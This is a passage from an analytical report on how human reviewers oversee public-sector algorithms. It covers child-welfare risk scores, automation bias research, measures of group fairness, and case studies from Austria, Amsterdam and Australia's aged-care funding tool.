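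The result also calls for caution because the trial took place in one county, hospital visits are only a proxy for maltreatment, and the researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combines them. But one check supports the result. For 11% of the children in the group with access, workers tried to see the score but could not because the tool was temporarily down. These children did about as well as those in the comparison group.

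*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial that found a benefit, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors' decisions came to agree more with the score, whereas the Colorado teams improved their choices without agreeing more with theirs. How often staff agree with a tool is therefore a poor measure of whether it is helping them.

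### Therapists, stroke exercises and wrong advice

In rehabilitation, a therapist's judgement of how well a patient moves affects which treatment the patient gets. Min Hun Lee of Singapore Management University has studied what happens when AI also assesses patients' movements. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, 2020) describes a system built from recordings of 15 stroke patients doing three arm exercises. Seven therapists from four hospitals tried the system, and its measurements of each patient's movements increased their trust in it. Such trust is useful only if it falls when the system is wrong, but the study was not mainly designed to test this.

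In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to judge the quality of stroke patients' movements, first without AI explanations and then with two kinds. One kind highlighted the features of the movement that had most influenced the AI. The other, a counterfactual explanation, described how the movement would have to differ for the AI to reach another conclusion.

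Both therapists and laypeople relied too much on wrong advice. Lee and Chew found that counterfactual explanations reduced this over-reliance by 21% compared with highlighted features. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' scores by 8.6 points with highlighted features and 2.8 with counterfactuals. The laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points respectively. Expertise therefore reduced the harm from wrong advice more than counterfactuals did, although the exact figures are unreliable because the study included only seven therapists.

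Despite this benefit, counterfactual explanations took more mental effort. Lee and Chew also noticed a gap between how useful people thought the system was and how much it helped them. An agency therefore can't rely on staff opinions of a tool's explanations to learn whether staff catch more errors.

An explanation can also make bad advice more persuasive. In an experiment on clinical decisions, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that better explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that give a range of values instead of a single one. People relied on the AI more with these explanations than with none, but not when the researchers hid key features from them. More reliance improves decisions only if the advice is usually better than the person's own judgement.

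*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises previous research as finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. For example, a therapist can replay a video to see whether the patient's shoulder really rose, but a social worker who reads that "previous contact with services" raised a family's score cannot easily check how much it should have counted.

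The timing of help also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a system that presented the case against its own advice only when users rated their trust in it at 8 out of 10 or higher. Over-reliance fell, and final decisions became more accurate in almost all the settings the researchers tried. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, designed interactive examples to help health professionals earlier, while they are learning to work with an AI system.

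### How strong automation bias is

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Both would lower the hit rate. But a reviewer might have reached the wrong decision even without the tool, so to isolate the tool's effect, researchers can record a person's judgement before and after the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a common measure: how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong result.

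Evidence of automation bias is more mixed than general warnings suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three studies with such experts did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

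Wrong AI results can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Lee and Chew's therapists also lost some accuracy. The difference between experts and online workers still matters for care agencies, because results from online workers who are paid to finish quickly may be a poor guide to how a nurse who knows the client would perform, though they may be a better guide for a nurse with 60 files to clear by the end of the day.

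One possible remedy is for the tool to withhold results when its confidence is low. Its users then see fewer wrong results but have to decide the hardest cases themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives (conditions the clinicians missed). If a missed need does several times the harm of an unneeded service, this approach could raise accuracy and still leave patients worse off.

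### What separates good detection from poor

Professionals' clearest advantage is having information that the tool lacks or has wrong. The Allegheny fault corrupted the figures used for the score, but screeners could see the correct ones in the records. The Colorado teams knew about the new allegation, which the model never received. Grimon and Mills think this omission helped, because it gave workers an obvious reason to contribute their own knowledge. A reviewer who sees only the tool's inputs and result has much less information to check the result against. In the Arkansas home care programme, officials could not explain the calculation, let alone find the mistake in it.

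Reviewers also need to know what the tool leaves out. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where a similar tool was new. Some workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. A worker who believes this might give a parent's recent conviction too little weight, assuming that the score already reflects it.

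#### Deciding before seeing the result

People who commit to a judgement before they see the tool's result have something to compare it with, and earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. But the effect is not reliable. In an experiment on choosing exercises for people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found nearly the same over-reliance whether participants saw the AI's explanation at once (58%) or after making their own decision (59%).

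The Douglas County meetings show the opposite danger. Teams discussed a report and reached a first decision before looking at the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which the score changed the decision, both times towards more action after a score of 16 or 20. When a score differed from the team's judgement, workers usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool put too much weight on old records. They were often right about what information the tool lacked, but they never questioned a score that matched their judgement. This way of working won't reveal a mistake that the team and the tool share.

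In Grimon and Mills' trial, the team heard the full allegation, then saw the score, then discussed what to do. The score could therefore shape the discussion before anyone had to defend a decision. The two counties differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that this order is better. But it suggests that a first judgement works best as a private note the reviewer can still change, rather than a decision the whole team has already announced.

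#### Feedback

Reviewers can only learn from mistakes they hear about. When a child protection team closes a report, the family often never knows that anyone reported it, and the team may hear nothing more unless someone calls again. An unneeded investigation is much easier to notice, because an investigator visits and finds little wrong. Workers who learn mainly from what they see would tend to become better at avoiding unneeded investigations than at spotting real dangers. The Colorado trial shows no clear sign of learning. The reduction in harm was about the same for children who entered the trial in each of the first three quarters, though the estimates are imprecise.

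Training can supply some of the missing feedback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that it include cases the trainers know the tool gets wrong. The Colorado workers practised on such cases before the trial. In one, a child had no recorded history, and so probably a low score, but the report contained a clear allegation of sexual abuse that the law required the workers to investigate. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people who repeatedly see an algorithm make the same mistake begin to rely on it less, even when it is more accurate than they are.

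#### Workload and effort

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Experiments support this only in part. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies of time pressure have had conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

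The evidence about effort is more direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors. If a care agency's form takes one click to accept a result and ten minutes to change it, staff will probably catch a smaller share of wrong results, however careful they are.

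In the successful Colorado trial, workers had time to think: teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those the team discussed for at least 15 minutes or described as uncertain in its notes. A reviewer who has to clear a file every minute or two could not look into a family's history as thoroughly, so these results are not good evidence that an agency with much heavier workloads would see the same benefits.

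#### Blame for disagreeing

Reviewers may hesitate to disagree with an algorithm if they could be blamed for disagreeing but not for agreeing. In one Douglas County meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a report "because of the score". Under Allegheny's approval rule, a screener needed permission to close a report with a mandatory label but not to investigate it. This may be defensible when missing a danger is worse than investigating unnecessarily, but it also makes wrong high scores harder to correct.

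De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, presumably because people who expect questions look for evidence before they decide. This effect depends on someone asking reviewers about the results they accept as well as those they change. Having to answer for a decision is different from being punished for an override, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that an override should not harm a reviewer's career where managers judge staff by how many cases they complete. Otherwise, a reviewer who investigates a doubtful result ends up with a worse record than a colleague who approves it without reading the file.

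## Why checking single cases can miss discrimination

Even a reviewer who reads every file carefully sees one client at a time. She can judge whether a result suits that client, but not whether the tool makes the same mistake more often for one group than for another.

### Why one file looks fine

Suppose a tool gives a wrong result to 10% of the clients in one group and 15% of those in another, and each wrong result comes with a plausible reason, such as too few points for bathing. A worker who sees 15 clients from each group a month would see an average of 18 errors a year in the first group and 27 in the second. Chance alone can produce or hide a difference of that size. Even if she learned of every error, she would have only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in a year's cases.

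If the two error rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of cases she needs from each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 10% and 15%, *n* is about 680 cases per group. At 15 clients a month from each group, the worker would need nearly four years to collect that many. An agency that pooled the records of 20 such workers would have enough in under three months. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10% versus 12.5%, requires about 2,500 cases per group.

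### Equal decisions and equal errors

People who compare groups have to choose what should be equal. A tool has equal decision rates, which researchers call statistical parity, if the same share of each group receives a given decision. It has equal error rates if people in the same situation are equally likely to get a wrong result whichever group they belong to. For example, a home help tool with equal error rates misses the same share of people who need help in each group and approves the same share of those who don't.

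A tool can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for home help, and that 60 of the applicants in group A and 40 in group B need it:

| | Group A (60 need help) | Group B (40 need help) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool 1: people approved | 50 | 50 |
| Tool 1: needs missed | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Tool 1: approved without need | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
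| Tool 2: people approved | 58 | 42 |
| Tool 2: needs missed | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Tool 2: approved without need | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

Tool 1 approves equal numbers from both groups but misses needs four times as often in group A. Tool 2 makes errors at the same rate in both groups but approves 16 more people in group A. When groups really differ in need, no tool that does better than guesswork can equalise both approval rates and error rates.

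Equal decision rates are a sensible standard when there is no good reason for the groups' rates to differ, or when nobody can measure need reliably. Equal error rates allow one group to get more help because it needs more, but checking them requires an accurate record of who needed help. If assessors have long underrated one group's pain, some wrong refusals will be recorded as correct. A tool that copies the assessors could then appear to treat both groups equally.

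### Austria's formula for job seekers

A formula can also explicitly treat groups differently. The Austrian public employment service (AMS) built a model, AMAS, to predict each job seeker's chance of finding work. Kayser-Bril (2019) reported in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that the model gave lower scores to women and disabled people. Slides by the researcher Doris Allhutter show that its inputs included sex, age group, citizenship, health impairment, occupational group and, for women only, care duties.

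*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that the AMS published an illustrative version of the model in which being female lowered the score by 0.14. This version was a logistic regression, so its score is the logarithm of the odds of finding work, and subtracting 0.14 cuts those odds by about 13%. If a man's predicted chance is 50%, a woman with otherwise identical entries has a predicted chance of about 46.5%.

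The deduction's effect on a woman's support would have depended on her score. AMAS sorted job seekers into classes with high, medium and low chances. The AMS planned to give most support to the medium class and to send people in the low class to outside providers instead of supporting them itself. The deduction could therefore have helped a woman by moving her from the high class to the medium class, or harmed her by moving her from the medium class to the low class. According to Allhutter's slides, young people, people over 50 and disabled people were "supposed to retain full support", so some of them might have kept it despite a low score.

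The head of the AMS said the model counted care duties only for women because, in the data, they had little effect on men's job prospects. The service argued more generally that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. These arguments defend the model's predictions but don't settle how the service should use them. If employers avoid hiring mothers, an accurate model will give mothers lower scores. Withdrawing help from people with low scores then adds to their disadvantage, while giving them more help reduces it.

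The AMS promised that its advisers would make the final decision, including whether someone received expensive training for skilled work. That promise became central to a five-year legal dispute. In August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system because it saw no sufficient legal basis and considered the profiling a prohibited form of automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but the authority took the case to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which ordered a new review. The highest court did accept that the employment service's statute was clear enough about which data the AMS could process and why, according to an extract published by gesetzefinden.at (2023).

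On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that AMAS did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the system (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The system no longer existed by then; VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete its data and development work in 2020, and that its head ruled out a revival.

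The ruling relied on the advisers' authority, which is a safeguard for single cases. An adviser who moved a woman out of the low class would have helped her, but would not have known how many other women the same deduction had put there.

### Whether Allegheny's workers narrowed the gap

Reviewers can reduce a disparity without being able to see it. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions of Allegheny County's call screeners with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose risk score was at least 15 out of 20. The policy was hypothetical because the county has never let the tool decide alone. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 points under the screeners' actual decisions.

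The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations and got these investigation rates:

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
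| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held. The imagined policy would also have investigated more children overall than the workers did, which might explain some of its larger gap. But even the "mandatory" label for the highest scores, which only 26% of children received, went to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The gap in the workers' decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced, so the study shows that they kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions, not that their decisions became much more equal.

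These figures measure decision rates, so a smaller gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers who used it. In the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers no longer say which was better.

The researchers also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors to learn how they disagreed with the tool. The workers considered each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. A GroupLens blog post of the same title (2022) describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. She considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's present situation. If old records raise Black families' scores more often, many separate decisions like this would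 narrow the racial gap even if no worker intended this. Some of the workers' other disagreements with the tool widened the gap.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with a tool that decides alone "purely theoretical" and instead examine whether introducing the tool changed what workers did. Using records from 2010 to 2020, they found that before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The gap was still 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, so differences in risk explained little of it.

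After the tool was introduced, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both changes were concentrated among high-risk reports, for which the tool often recommends investigation by default. An independent replication would be valuable because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped write the report on the tool's development, and especially because Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a much smaller change over a shorter period.

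The two studies can both be right. A tool may produce a larger racial gap than the workers would and still help them narrow their own, for instance by making decisions more consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between workers after the tool was introduced. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children involved with that county's child protection service were Black, so this result is based on a small number of Black children.

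### When overseers add discrimination

Other reviewers have made disparities worse. Cheng and colleagues cite research on bail hearings in which judges increased racial inequality by departing from a tool's recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied the same problem in a controlled experiment, though with recruitment and banking staff rather than care staff.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

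About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

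The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI graded that applicant two levels above the other. This weak influence was still enough to reverse which gender they favoured on average. Someone reading a single decision, or even all 12 by the same person, would probably have seen independent judgement.

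The professionals' own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about equally with and without AI. A fair tool therefore neither increased the influence of these biases nor removed it. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well.

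The professionals in the experiment saw only the short list of characteristics that the generic AI used, whereas the Allegheny screeners could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. The experiment's choices also involved strangers and a few euros, so the results may not carry over to a social worker who has met the client. But the experiment gives an agency good reason not to assume that a warning and the power to override will prevent discrimination.

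### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair tool

Amsterdam tested its welfare tool, Smart Check, for bias before using it, but the pilot still produced unexpected disparities. Biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Netherlands, most notoriously in the childcare benefits scandal. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a higher share of incorrect applications. Smart Check scored each application using 15 items of information and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

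The city trained the tool on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with this data. The city admitted that its labelling of past applications was open to subjective interpretation, so the tool could learn the caseworkers' biases. The data also contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than the tool would process in practice. More than half of the applications were labelled "investigation worthy", but the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

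At the end of 2021 the development team presented the plan to the Participatieraad, a council of residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also considered the use of personal data disproportionate to the few irregularities the tool might find, and thought there was too little transparency and democratic control. The team removed variables that might discriminate but continued with the project.

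Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the verdict on bias depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

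The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst on that measure in the tests, and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

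To correct this, the team reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other applications. This weakened the association between a non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal. However, the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also differed more between full-time parents, whom the team had not tried to protect from bias in this way, and other applicants.

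The city then used Smart Check on real applications in mid-2023. The direction of the bias changed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed.

The city gives a more favourable account, saying the tool seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its method and worked from totals the city supplied, so its more detailed account deserves more weight. Neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports explains why the bias reversed. The pilot lasted only a few months, which may have been too short to distinguish a real reversal from chance.

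The pilot's design made this harder to resolve because Smart Check fully replaced the old screening process, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Missouri did make such a comparison, calculating its old and new home care scores side by side.

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He argued that the tool risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify this. Later that month the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped development because he could not be certain the tool would avoid unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

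### What a group-level check needs

To compare error rates, an agency needs outcome data, including data on people the tool did not flag and people the agency refused. If an agency investigates only flagged applications, it learns about wrong flags but not about the problems it missed. Home care has the same difficulty, because a client who is wrongly refused may disappear from the records. An agency can collect the missing data by asking independent assessors to visit a random sample of applicants, including some it turned down.

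The agency also needs to know which clients belong to which group, because a tool can produce unequal results even when it leaves out the characteristic that defines a group. None of Smart Check's inputs stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, but its designers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them. Without separate records of sex, ethnicity or disability, nobody could have tested whether that happened.

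Such records are sensitive, and data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual files, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned totals by characteristics such as gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. This lets outsiders examine a tool without seeing anyone's file, though they have to trust the agency's figures. Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so an agency that wants a reliable audit should also keep the exact data and code behind each version of the tool.

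Agencies need different methods to check small groups. Even with unlimited records for the majority, an agency needs about 400 cases from the smaller group to tell an error rate of 15% from one of 10%. Dividing clients further makes each group smaller, and the sex, citizenship, age and health categories in the Austrian model alone create 36 combinations. If an agency finds errors in 9 of the 60 cases in a group, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. Reporting that range is more honest than saying the check found no significant difference. The agency can narrow the range by combining several years of records or sharing results with other agencies that use the same tool.

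Some tests don't need many clients. An auditor can enter the same case twice, changing only the client's sex, and compare the results. This method can also reveal gender bias in AI-written summaries. With Austria's published formula, it would expose the 0.14 deduction. It would not reveal discrimination through a proxy such as work history, because that entry would stay the same in both versions. For a very small group, experienced reviewers can also reread every file together and look for a shared cause of the errors.

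Reviewers' decisions need the same scrutiny as the tool's results. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias and, after discussions with experts, suggest reviewing overrides too. If staff correct low funding levels more often for clients with persistent relatives, for example, a fair tool can still lead to unequal care. Comparing results before and after review would show whether reviewers had narrowed or widened gaps between groups of clients.

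Finally, someone has to be obliged to run these checks and act on the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. In Amsterdam, an alderman had to decide whether the Smart Check tool met the city's condition on discrimination and answer to the council for his decision. He stopped it because the city had failed to show that it didn't discriminate, without waiting for proof that it did.

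## The power to override a funding decision

Stopping a whole tool protects future clients, but a client with a wrong result needs someone to change it now. In Australia, the people who assess older clients for home care have been unable to change the results of two algorithms since 1 November 2025, when the national Support at Home programme began. One algorithm places each client in one of eight funding levels, and the other assigns a priority category that affects how long the client waits for the money.

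The funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A mistake of one level gives the client A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year too much or too little, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

### How the tool sets a level

An assessor interviews the client and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. It contains 11 clinically validated instruments, including tests of memory and mobility and scales for incontinence and depression. Assessors use only the instruments relevant to the client's situation. The classification algorithm then applies fixed rules to the answers.

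To set the funding for each combination of answers, experts estimated how much support a person who gave those answers would need. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best method is to assess many people, find out what care they need and check whether the services they get lead to good outcomes. No public evidence shows that anyone did this. The algorithm therefore applies expert opinion about people with similar answers, and an expert who has met the client cannot correct it.

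The article also warns that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If an assessor used all of them and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or about 43%. The actual risk is probably smaller, because few clients need every instrument and many errors would not change a client's level.

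The government collected data for the classification system in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data in a report published among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Fewer than 3% of participants completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance.

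Taylor Fry limited its opinion to whether the data suited a system that would work alongside funding assessments. It did not examine whether the algorithm would perform well enough to work without a human decision-maker. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding directly.

### How assessors lost the override

The trade news site HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who helped design the tool, said her working group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

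Assessors learned of the change just before it took effect. In a message drafted for 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department told them they could override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They were not to move a client from, say, level 3 to level 4. Officials also prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations that day.

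In law, a human official called an assessment delegate still makes the decision, approving services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and setting the funding level under section 78. But according to an internal email of October 2025, delegates must set the level using the methods the rules prescribe, which for Support at Home means using the algorithm.

Senator Paul Scarr told Parliament that he had found the ban on overrides on page 37 of a user guide for assessors, but that the rule the guide referred to did not mention overriding (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). He sat on the committee that had scrutinised the rules, and he said nobody had suggested that guidelines would forbid overrides.

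Assessors cannot override a result just because the rule does not mention overrides. If the Act requires delegates to follow a prescribed method and the method contains no exception, they have no power to create one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the results. Restoring the override would therefore take more than a new edition of the user guide.

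### What happened when clients objected

About 800 older people had asked for a review of their assessment by the time the Hindustan Times article appeared, during the Ombudsman's investigation. The website Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
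| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. This is not the algorithm's error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review and to persist with it. The figures also don't show how many clients withdrew because someone had solved the problem and how many withdrew because they gave up.

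Ageing Australia, an industry body, claimed to have more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The industry has a financial interest, since care providers earn more when clients get more funding. Hand-picked examples can show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

Some of the most serious complaints concern the priority category. SBS News reported that John Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before his funding came through. The Ombudsman heard from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, wants assessors to be able to override decisions that are clearly wrong. A person with this disease may need far more help by the time the funding arrives than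 they did at the assessment, and an assessor who knows the diagnosis can foresee that.

In an online forum, one assessor described getting around the ban by manipulating the answers to get better results for clients, according to HelloCare (2026). A single post cannot show how widespread the practice is, but this assessor, like the nurses in Arkansas, had to choose between an accurate record and adequate care. False answers also make the data that officials need to improve the algorithm less reliable.

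### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced his investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how a client's answers produced a result. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt. One called for plain explanations, published algorithms and a way to seek review, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

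Anderson also criticised the department's supervision of assessors. According to *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, UA.News' summary of the Guardian's coverage, the department had not ensured that assessment organisations met the quality-control requirements in their contracts, or checked that every assessor had the mandatory clinical qualifications. Giving unqualified assessors the power to override results would be risky, but relying on the algorithm is also risky because it depends on the answers they record.

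The investigation did not establish whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, but Anderson said that many were inappropriate, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Without a measured error rate, the report is stronger evidence that clients could not understand or correct their results than that the results were often wrong. Anderson called for an independent clinical evaluation, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes.

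In its reply, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 others completed in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the classification algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The tool did change at the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) told staff to restart many assessments still in progress on 1 November 2025 so that they would use the right version. Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had also acknowledged that nobody had consulted the public on the final algorithm or audited it.

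The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a client's result. If they can, advocates could recalculate a surprising level to check it, as care providers do in Missouri.

Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the client's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases.

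### Parliament's bill and the government's alternative

The Senate had already tried to restore the override. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a client's needs or priority.

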